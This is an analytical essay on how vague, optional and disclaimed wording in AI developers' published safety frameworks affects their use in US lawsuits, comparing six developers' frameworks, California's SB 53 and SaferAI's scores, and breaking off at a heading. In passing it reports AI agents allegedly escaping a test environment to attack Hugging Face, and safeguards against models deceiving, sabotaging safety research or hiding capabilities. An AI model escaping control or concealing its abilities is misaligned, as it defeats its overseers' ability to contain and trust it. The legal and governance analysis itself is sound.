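# Vague, Discretionary and Disclaimed Language in AI Safety Frameworks: What It Does to Their Use in Court

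## What are AI safety frameworks, and how can a company's own policy be used in court?

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI models describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models, such as help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. The major developers began publishing these policies voluntarily, before California required them to, and under various names. OpenAI, for example, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses the term "frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

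A typical framework consists largely of thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stated safeguards. The developer tests a model and is supposed to add those safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. According to Fortune (2026), a model that reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity is supposed to get safeguards against acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the model had reached this threshold and lacked those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, in which it had tried to clarify what it meant.

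Disputes like this one are likely to recur, because developers write their frameworks in loose language. They use qualifiers, words such as "may" or "as appropriate" that weaken a commitment, and they reserve discretion to interpret, waive, override or amend the framework. Some add a disclaimer, a statement that the policy creates no obligation, no contract or no standard of care. How far this language keeps a court from using a framework against the developer depends on the legal purpose for which someone offers it, because a phrase that defeats one use may not affect another. Under United States law, the four most important purposes are to help prove negligence, to enforce the framework as a contract, to show that the developer deceived the public, and to support punitive damages.

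### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the decision to release a model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework or about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement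 was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that makes a prohibited statement or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General may sue for it.

The Act therefore makes a developer's commitments binding without settling what they should be, so a company can limit what it must comply with by committing to little. California State Assembly staff wrote in a committee analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies check their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. New York and Illinois have followed with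 similar schemes. California may still abandon this approach. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor announced recommendations, which are not law, that the state set baseline safety standards instead of the companies.

A private victim gets nothing from the penalty. The Act is also narrow, since "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. But the Act's duties are cumulative and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Anyone who suffers a smaller harm has to rely on that existing law.

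### The hospital example

A hypothetical developer publishes a safety framework stating that it will apply "appropriate" safeguards to dangerous models. Another clause allows the company's leaders to accept residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A third disclaims all obligations. The developer releases a model, and criminals use it to attack a hospital's computer network, forcing the hospital to shut down. The hospital has never bought anything from the developer, agreed to anything with it, or otherwise dealt with it.

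Public officials already fear a similar scenario. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the state's lawyers said rogue AI agents might interfere with hospital systems, power grids and financial institutions.

### Negligence and the standard of care

The hospital's most obvious claim is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Negligence is state law, made mostly by judges, and the details vary. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the usual elements as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

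Duty is the legal obligation to take care towards someone. The developer can owe the hospital this duty even if the two have never dealt with each other. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the general duty of reasonable care does not come from contract, and that a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. There are exceptions, and one could hurt the hospital's case. Courts often find no duty to prevent harm by third parties, such as criminals, unless the defendant had a special relationship with them or actively increased the danger. Choi adds that some courts might find no duty towards distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen when the developer released the model.

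Breach is the failure to meet the standard of care, the level of caution that the law demands. This is ordinarily the care that a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances, and a jury decides what that care is. The test is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a technique in common use. It also cannot rely on matching its competitors if the whole industry takes too few precautions, but it does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use. Choi suggests that AI methods are changing too fast for anyone to agree on what is reasonable, so developers might fit better under the "customary care" standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers, which is based on what practitioners actually do. Under that standard, rival developers' published frameworks would presumably matter more, as some of the best available evidence of custom. They matter even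 under the ordinary standard, because courts generally treat departure from an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

To prove factual causation, the hospital must show that it would have escaped the harm if the developer had taken proper care. The developer may answer that no available safeguard would have stopped these attackers. The hospital must also prove proximate cause, meaning that the harm was not too remote or unforeseeable, which is harder because criminals carried out the attack. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They think that AI companies' own acknowledgment of misuse risks will tend to show that it was foreseeable. The framework could therefore help the hospital prove causation whether or not the developer broke it.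 A company that has set a threshold for cyberattack capability will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a cyberattack, even if its framework uses vague words such as "appropriate".

None of this is settled, and states may well differ. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a case similar to the hospital's, in which a bad actor builds a destructive computer worm with a model that its developer released without careful testing or effective safeguards. They find liability plausible under existing law. But they also note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and that when they wrote in 2024 there was little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models.

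The last element is injury, and the kind of loss matters. Negligence law protects mainly against bodily harm and property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, such as lost profits, although a minority allow them within limits. If the shutdown cost the hospital only revenue, its claim could fail for that reason, whatever the framework contained. The claim is much stronger if the attack also ruined equipment, and patients who were physically harmed would have their own claims.

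### A company's own rules as evidence

To prove breach, the hospital will want to show the jury the developer's framework. Under the general American rule, a defendant's internal policy is usually admissible as evidence of what reasonable care required, but it does not itself set the standard. The Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) illustrates this rule.

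Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The parties agreed to let the jury see the store's manual, which contained instructions such as "Never leave a spill unattended." Witnesses disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. Wright's lawyers relied on the manual from jury selection to closing argument, and at their request the judge gave the jury a two-part instruction. First, jurors could consider any violation of the manual, along with all the other evidence, in deciding whether Wal-Mart was negligent. Second, such violations helped to show how much care Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000 and found her 30% at fault, which reduced her award to $420,000.

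The Indiana Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial because of two errors in the second part. The first was the assumption that a company's rules show what it regards as ordinary care. Wal-Mart might have written strict rules about spills to keep the store attractive or protect its merchandise, or chosen to do more than it thought the law required. The second error was treating Wal-Mart's opinion of ordinary care as relevant. The standard is objective, so that opinion would not matter even if the manual recorded it accurately. The court wrote, "This door swings both ways." A company's belief that it is being careful is no defence if its conduct falls short, nor does it owe more because it thinks it ought to do more than the law requires.

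The court did not reject the first part of the instruction. Wal-Mart had not contested the manual's admissibility, so the judges did not need to rule on it, but they read earlier Indiana cases as supporting it and quoted a treatise's statement that company rules are "generally admissible but not conclusive". They also gave a policy reason for the rule, which is that it "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm". If strict manuals raised the legal standard for the companies that wrote them, companies would have a reason to write lax ones.

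The hospital can therefore probably offer the framework as one piece of evidence about what a careful developer would do. The developer can reply that it was aiming higher than the law requires, and it can ask the judge to warn the jury that the framework is not the legal test. A clause denying that the policy sets the standard of care would largely repeat what *Wright* already provides on this point. But if the developer promised only the safeguards its leaders thought "appropriate", and reasonable care called for stronger ones, it was negligent even if it followed its framework exactly.

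Some courts are more restrictive. The Indiana Supreme Court cited *Sherman v. Robinson*, a 1992 New York decision, for the proposition that when a company's rules demand more than reasonable care, breaking them cannot count as evidence of negligence. In such a court, the developer would want to argue that its framework is stricter than the law. Vague drafting makes that harder, since a promise of "appropriate" safeguards does not sound like a promise of more than reasonable ones.

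### Contract, deception and punitive damages

Developers publish their frameworks, whereas Wal-Mart wrote its manual for employees. Publication makes it easier to argue that a framework is a promise or a public claim as well as evidence of care.

In a contract claim, the plaintiff argues that the developer made a promise and must pay for breaking it, whether or not it was careless. The promise must be definite enough for a court to enforce, and the plaintiff usually has to be a party to the contract or someone the parties intended to benefit. Courts sometimes infer a contract from how people have behaved. Loose language harms contract claims the most. If the wording leaves the developer free not to perform, the promise is illusory and there is no contract, and a clear disclaimer may show that the developer never meant to be bound. Contract is the hospital's weakest claim, because it had no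 dealings with the developer from which a contract could arise. A business customer that had paid for access to the model would have a better argument, though it would still have to overcome the disclaimer.

A deception claim depends on what the audience understood the developer to be claiming, and it does not require a contract. Courts and regulators look at the net impression, which is the overall message a reasonable consumer would take away, fine print included. The developer may answer that its statement was puffery, too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Public authorities bring many of these cases. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute in its caption. In July 2026, AI agents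 running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that the agents had got out of the testing environment, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters, in a statement that Barmann quoted, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. A hospital that had never relied on the developer's assurances would find it difficult to bring such a claim itself, but the Attorney General could sue over the same statements.

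Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. The hospital could get them only if it first won on negligence or some other wrong, and it would then have to prove something worse than carelessness. In California and many other states, conscious disregard is enough, which means that the defendant knew of a probable danger to others and deliberately failed to avoid it. The framework matters here as evidence of what the developer knew. The threshold shows that the company had identified the danger in advance, and any record of its leaders accepting the residual risk shows who made the decision and what information they had. The clause that allowed them to accept that risk might defeat a claim that they broke a promise, but it does not change what they knew about the danger.

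## What do current frameworks commit developers to, and what do they leave open?

Real frameworks are more mixed than the hypothetical one in the hospital example. The leading developers use a lot of vague wording and reserve considerable discretion, but they also make firm commitments, mostly about procedure and timing. None seems to have added an express disclaimer.

This section compares six frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* from February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated.

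These documents differ in legal status. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is the one SB 53 requires, and uses its older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The California Attorney General could therefore seek a penalty if OpenAI broke a commitment in the Frontier Governance Framework, but would probably have a harder time if Anthropic broke one that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A plaintiff suing for negligence could offer either document as evidence.

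### Qualifiers

The simplest way to loosen a commitment is to add a qualifier. xAI writes that it continues to "design and deploy the following safeguards into our models, as appropriate". The three safeguards are training models to refuse harmful requests, giving them high-priority instructions to refuse, and filtering queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The words "as appropriate" make it impossible to tell from the framework alone whether a particular model must have all three. Google applies the same phrase to its entire risk management process.

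When a framework says a developer "may" do something, the action is optional. xAI says it "will investigate" critical incidents it identifies, but only that it "may" cut off the user accounts involved. It also "may" shut down a system if it determines that leaving the system running "would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk". Read literally, this clause lets xAI keep running a system after concluding that doing so is unjustifiable. xAI does commit that it "will take appropriate measures" to keep risks acceptable, but "appropriate" is vague, and the measures it then lists are ones it "may" choose.

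Meta qualifies one of its security commitments by cost. When a model reaches the "critical" threshold, Meta commits to protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The equivalent commitment for models at the lower "high" threshold has no such limit. On its face, the security commitment is weaker for the more dangerous models, although Meta may not have intended that.

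### Undefined levels of risk

Some commitments sound strict but depend on a level of risk that the developer has not defined. xAI "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It gives no figure or description that would let an outsider tell an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. It says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the framework sets out no tiers.

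OpenAI uses an identical sentence about risk tiers but does describe the tiers. Its top tier for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These descriptions would help the hospital's expert witness explain how dangerous a model was. But OpenAI does not state in this document which tier makes a risk unacceptable or which safeguards each tier requires. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

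Google sets its cyberattack threshold at the point where a model gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but its glossary defines neither "sufficient" nor "severe". Microsoft is more definite. It rates a model's dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks, as low, medium, high or critical, describes each level, and commits to safeguards that bring the rating down to low or medium. But the descriptions contain vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and Microsoft has not yet written descriptions for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

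Meta comes closest to a numerical standard. Its criteria for releasing a model that poses a high biological risk include a minimum score on BioTIER, a test covering information that could help someone make biological weapons. The minimum is 80% of requests refused or answered safely, or 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round the safeguards. A court could apply these numbers easily, but Meta introduces them as "an illustrative example" and says it may change its tests over time, so it is unclear whether releasing a model that scored 70% where the minimum is 80% would break the framework.

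### Who judges, decides and interprets

Many clauses make the developer the sole judge of whether it has met its own commitment. For example, Google recommends a level of security for models that reach each of its critical thresholds. It will treat the risk as acceptable if it has applied that level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". This alternative greatly weakens the recommendation, because Google can comply by deciding that less security is enough. But Google still has to make an assessment, so a plaintiff could try to show that Google made none or that its stated conclusion was not genuine.

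Anthropic's framework sets an objective test but leaves Anthropic to apply it. The company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report, its periodic account of the dangers its models pose, if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", which resembles the reasonable-person test in negligence. The people who apply this test are the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy), the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body outside the board). Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable.

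Several frameworks give executives the final say. At Microsoft, senior officers or their delegates "will make the final decision" on whether to approve a recommendation to deploy a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". Meta gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it.

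A clause of this type specifies who in the company makes the final decision, but it does not necessarily allow that person to disregard the rest of the framework. For example, if Microsoft's officers approved a model that still had a high rating after safeguards, they would be using their authority to make the final decision but departing from the company's commitment to bring the rating down. A plaintiff can also use the clause to identify whom to question.

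Anthropic goes further and makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, so the person who approves a release may also have decided what the rules on releases mean. As checks, Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and employees can report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Nothing in the policy makes the officer's interpretation binding on outsiders, so a court could presumably interpret the policy for itself.

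### Goals and notices of change

Developers also publish statements that they expressly describe as less than a commitment. The clearest example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic requires itself to maintain this roadmap and promises to grade its progress publicly, but describes the contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It has therefore committed to setting goals and reporting its progress, but not to meeting the goals.

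Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the outcome of one of these goals. Anthropic pays outsiders for finding "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that could match or beat their combined efforts by January 1, 2027. It expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It reported that it had reached the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. If it had missed the date, it would have had to report the failure but would not have broken the policy.

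The distinction is less clear in the policy itself. In a table of its plans, Anthropic lists much the same goal under the words "We will", and in a footnote it describes that column's contents as "commitments" taken from elsewhere. A plaintiff would quote the table, and Anthropic would reply that it calls the column an overview in the same footnote and says plainly in the introduction that Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. A second column contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

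Almost all frameworks include a notice that the company's approach may change. Google and xAI use nearly identical sentences beginning "We may change our approach over time as we gain". Microsoft expects to revise its framework "significantly over time", and Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". These notices mainly warn readers that the company may rewrite the document. xAI also has a clause that lets it depart from the current version. After listing its safeguards, it writes that it "may change its approach from that listed above in order to make additional improvements". Because the clause covers only improvements, it would be a poor defence if the company removed a safeguard to save money.

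### Firm commitments

Each of the six developers also makes commitments that an outsider could check without deciding what "appropriate" or "acceptable" means. The table gives one example for each company, with a related matter the company leaves open.

| Developer | Firm commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | How much risk the benefits of a model can justify |
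| Google | Review the framework, and its own adherence to it, at least once a year | Whether to change anything after the review |
| Meta | Hold back a model that passes a first cyberattack threshold until it has completed harder tests | Which scores on the harder tests make the risk "high" |
| Microsoft | Check models covered by the framework for warning signs at least every six months | Which benchmarks to use, within some stated criteria |
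| OpenAI | Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Which changes are material |
| xAI | Carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year | What level of risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's schedule is among the most precise. A Risk Report must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, and at least 200 employees must receive an unredacted version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next one is due by February 2027, and outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic meets that deadline.

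Most of the firm commitments are procedural and set out when a company will test, review, report or publish. A few concern substance. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. A court could measure the new filters against that earlier system. Microsoft writes that "we will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. That consequence is definite, but Microsoft decides whether its mitigation is sufficient.

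This pattern is inconvenient for someone in the hospital's position. Suppose the hypothetical developer had promised to publish a risk report every six months and was two months late. The hospital could prove the lapse from the dates alone, but it would struggle to show that publishing on time would have prevented the attack. Weak safeguards are much more obviously connected to the attack, but developers' commitments about safeguards are their least clear.

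### No express disclaimers

Among the leading developers, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI contain no disclaimers, and Meta's appears to contain none either. This finding does not extend to companion documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53.

The nearest thing to a disclaimer is a footnote in which Google quotes a warning from RAND, a research organisation, that RAND's security benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google uses the quotation only to explain that it follows RAND's general security goals and not its list of concrete measures, but a developer could easily write the same warning about its own framework.

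Anthropic calls its policy "our voluntary framework". That describes how the company adopted the policy, but it does not settle whether the policy has legal effects afterwards, since people also enter contracts voluntarily. Anthropic also warns that it "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting, so it says it cannot promise a result, but it still promises to maintain protections. Its statements about Roadmap goals and industry-wide recommendations each limit one part of the policy too, and none of them denies that the policy as a whole has legal effect.

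OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of "how we fulfill our regulatory obligations" and names the laws it is meant to satisfy, which is almost the opposite of a disclaimer. A clause denying that the document created any obligation would be hard to reconcile with that statement, and it could hardly release OpenAI from SB 53's requirement to comply with its own framework. Such a clause might still help in a private lawsuit, so the absence of disclaimers could be temporary. Any of these companies could add one when it revises its framework.

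### How specific are the commitments overall?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, tried to measure what frameworks commit developers to. They examined the frameworks of twelve developers: the six already discussed and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", so the results partly reflect how often developers used discretionary language.

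The median overall score was 18%. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33%. A framework that combined the best-scoring provision on each criterion would have reached 51%. That figure may interest a plaintiff, because it suggests that most developers could commit to much more using existing provisions. But it is not good evidence of what the industry actually does, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, companies with less advanced models may find it easy to publish ambitious commitments when they face less pressure to carry them out.

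The scores were especially low on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, with every developer below 25%. None stated its tolerance as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Developers scored much higher on explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, including who makes the decision. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50%. In a lawsuit, then, a framework will often help identify who accepted a risk without showing how much risk the company had allowed that person to accept.

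Developers were also more precise about securing their models than about preventing misuse by users. Amazon scored 74% on security, partly because it named specific encryption standards, while no company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, which has no equivalent yet for AI misuse. The hospital's case concerns misuse, so it would depend on the less precise part of the framework.

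The study is limited because it scored only what the companies had published, and their conduct can be worse or better than the text. It notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. By contrast, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

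The researchers also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could earn marks for defining a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. Scoring required judgment, although several researchers reviewed the results and published their reasons. Some figures are inconsistent. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in one place and 42% in another. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

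The benchmark is also limited for legal purposes because it is aspirational, as Stelling and colleagues call it, and was never a test of reasonable care. A low score does not show that a company was negligent, and a high one may increase its legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

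Most of the scores are also out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, and other developers have revised their frameworks too. Some changes have made the wording more specific. For example, no developer scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, but Meta now publishes illustrative refusal rates. xAI has become less specific about risk tolerance. The version in the study set a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and the June 2026 version has no such figure.

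### The 2025 revisions by xAI and Google

xAI and Google both revised their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were working, which allowed Stelling and colleagues to compare the wording before and after. Both earlier versions date from February 2025. xAI published its revision in August and Google in September.

| Subject | February 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | External experts would test xAI's safeguards | xAI "may" give external testers unredacted versions of its publications |
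| xAI: emergencies | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" law enforcement |
| Google: safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) | Google "will" update them through adversarial testing and new threat models | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
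| Google: oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The changes in the table all made the commitments harder to enforce, but in different ways. xAI mostly replaced duties with options. Google did the same with its safety cases and also removed details that an outsider could have used to check its decisions, such as a growth rate and the names of the bodies responsible.

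Stelling and colleagues object that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell a sensible correction from a retreat. They do not conclude that either company became less careful. A company can strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, and it may have learned that an earlier commitment was a mistake. The researchers note that xAI's August version omitted the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capability, and this timing can add to the suspicion of a retreat.

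The current texts keep much of the looser wording. Google still says it "may" update its safety cases, compares progress with unspecified "historical rates", and still does not name the governance function that approves deployments. xAI now says it "will" give the authorities incident reports when the law requires them, which is somewhat firmer than its August 2025 wording on emergencies but adds little to its existing legal duties. A court would also need to establish which version was in force when the developer made the decision at issue. If xAI had failed to alert law enforcement to an emergency in the spring of 2025, the version that applied would have been the one that said "immediately".

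## How specific must a commitment be before a jury can apply it?

In a negligence case, a commitment doesn't have to meet any minimum level of specificity. Juries regularly apply the vague test of "reasonable care", so they can also apply a framework that contains words such as "appropriate". But the more specific a commitment is, the more a jury can conclude from the framework alone. If xAI had broken its old promise to notify law enforcement "immediately", jurors would mainly have needed to know when it found out about the emergency and when it called. If a company promises "appropriate" notification, jurors first have to decide what would have been appropriate.

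### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) illustrates the difference with speed limits. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance which speeds are unlawful, whereas a ban on driving at "an excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver was going too fast.

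In the best-known economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards purely by when a law gets its content. The difference is a matter of degree, and the wording is not decisive. In a later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) gives the example of a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances. The ban looks like a standard, but it works almost like a rule if everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. Similarly, a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would become much more definite if AI developers agreed on how to test safeguards. Choi doubts whether anyone can agree on reasonable practice while AI methods change so fast, which suggests that such agreement may take a while.

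Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends on cost. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to do the research in advance, but a standard costs more to use, because the people who must follow it and any court that applies it have to work out what it requires. A rule is therefore worth writing if people will apply it often enough for the total savings to exceed the extra cost of writing it.

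Suppose a developer would have to spend $1 million on research to set a reliable minimum test score for its safeguards. Deciding whether a model's safeguards are "appropriate" without that score costs $50,000 in staff and expert time, while checking them against the score would cost $10,000. The score would save $40,000 per decision, so the research would pay for itself after 25 decisions, or two and a half years at ten decisions a year.

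These decisions include every release the developer considers, whether or not anyone sues. Kaplow points out that an activity can be common even when few disputes about it reach a court, so the scarcity of AI lawsuits is a poor argument for vague frameworks. The speed of technical change is a better argument for them. Google and xAI each rewrote their February 2025 frameworks within about seven months, and in that time the developer in the example would have used its rule about six times. Kaplow answers that lawmakers can revise rules and that people benefit from the guidance in the meantime. That is true, but the developer would never break even if every revision required another $1 million of research.

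A developer also has less reason than a legislature to choose whichever form costs less overall, because it bears the whole cost of writing a precise commitment, while plaintiffs and courts bear much of the cost of interpreting a vague one. Kaplow mentions a similar problem with regulators, who may care more about their own costs than about those of the businesses they regulate.

### Bad fits and evasion

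The main objection to rules is that they fit some cases badly. They are over-inclusive when they forbid harmless conduct, and under-inclusive when they allow harmful conduct. Parchomovsky and Stein mention a driver who speeds to get a dying person to hospital. A court applying a standard could find this reasonable, but the driver has still broken a 55 mile-per-hour limit. A minimum refusal score for AI models would cause similar problems. It could delay the release of a model that is too weak to help any attacker, or allow the release of one that scores well but helps with a type of attack missing from the test.

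Kaplow thinks people exaggerate this objection because they compare crude rules with ideal standards. A rule can contain any number of distinctions and exceptions. A jury applying a standard will not consider every relevant fact, because the parties to an ordinary negligence case do not pay for numerous expert studies. Many safety regulations are more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what was safe. This reply is weaker for a major AI case, where the parties might well pay for such studies.

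Rules are also easier to evade. Kaplow accepts that precision can be a problem in tax law, because people who know exactly where the line is can arrange their affairs to stay just within it. In the same way, an AI developer that has promised a certain score on a named test can train its model on similar questions, which may raise the score without making the model much safer. If the developer had instead promised appropriate safeguards, a jury could find the safeguards inadequate despite the score.

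Parchomovsky and Stein recommend a third form, which they call a catalog. It lists specific items and then a general category, as in a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked car. A court cannot excuse someone who leaves a dog in the car, whatever the circumstances. It can extend the ban to a hamster, but not to an alligator, which is too unlike the animals people normally keep at home. People therefore get certainty about the common cases, and the lawmaker does not have to predict all the others.

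### One commitment in three versions

The developer in the hospital example could have written its cyberattack commitment in any of these forms. In each case, its framework defines the threshold by a test score.

| Version | Commitment | What would show that the developer broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | From March 1, 2027, we will release a model that reaches our cyberattack threshold only if it has refused at least 95% of the requests in our published misuse test within the previous 30 days. | A score below 95%, or no test in that period |
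| List | Before we release a model that reaches our cyberattack threshold, we will train it to refuse harmful requests, filter requests for attack code, monitor accounts for signs of an attack, and apply similar safeguards. | The absence of any named safeguard, or of one that is clearly similar and needed |
| Vague | We will apply appropriate safeguards to models that reach our cyberattack threshold. | Evidence, usually from experts, that the safeguards were inadequate |

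Suppose the developer released the model in May 2027 and its records show a score of 88%. Under the measurable version, jurors could find from the records alone that the developer broke its commitment, without understanding how the safeguards worked. That finding would not by itself make the developer liable, because under *Wright* a company's own policy does not set the legal standard. The developer could argue that reasonable care required only 85%, or that a model scoring 95% would have helped these attackers anyway, perhaps because they had split the attack into harmless-looking steps. If the score had been 96%, the hospital could not show a broken commitment, but it could still argue that a careful developer would have done more.

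Jurors can easily apply the list when a developer lacks something on it. A developer that had no filter would have broken its commitment, and could not excuse this by arguing that this model did not need one. The list is harder to apply when a developer had a filter that hardly worked, because there is no stated standard for how good the filter must be. Jurors would also have to decide what counts as a "similar" safeguard. Checking users' identities probably counts because it resembles account monitoring, but buying insurance against lawsuits does not.

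In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate security mitigations" and gives a "non-exhaustive list" of them, which includes encrypting the weights of unreleased models. A jury could easily decide whether OpenAI had encrypted those weights. For misuse, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" without a comparable list, so a jury would have less to judge OpenAI's conduct against.

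The hospital could still win under the vague version. If the developer had no safeguards, it broke its commitment on any reading. But if it had some safeguards and the hospital's experts testified that it needed better ones, the jury would have to decide how much protection was appropriate, with almost no help from the framework.

### Does "appropriate measures" add anything to reasonable care?

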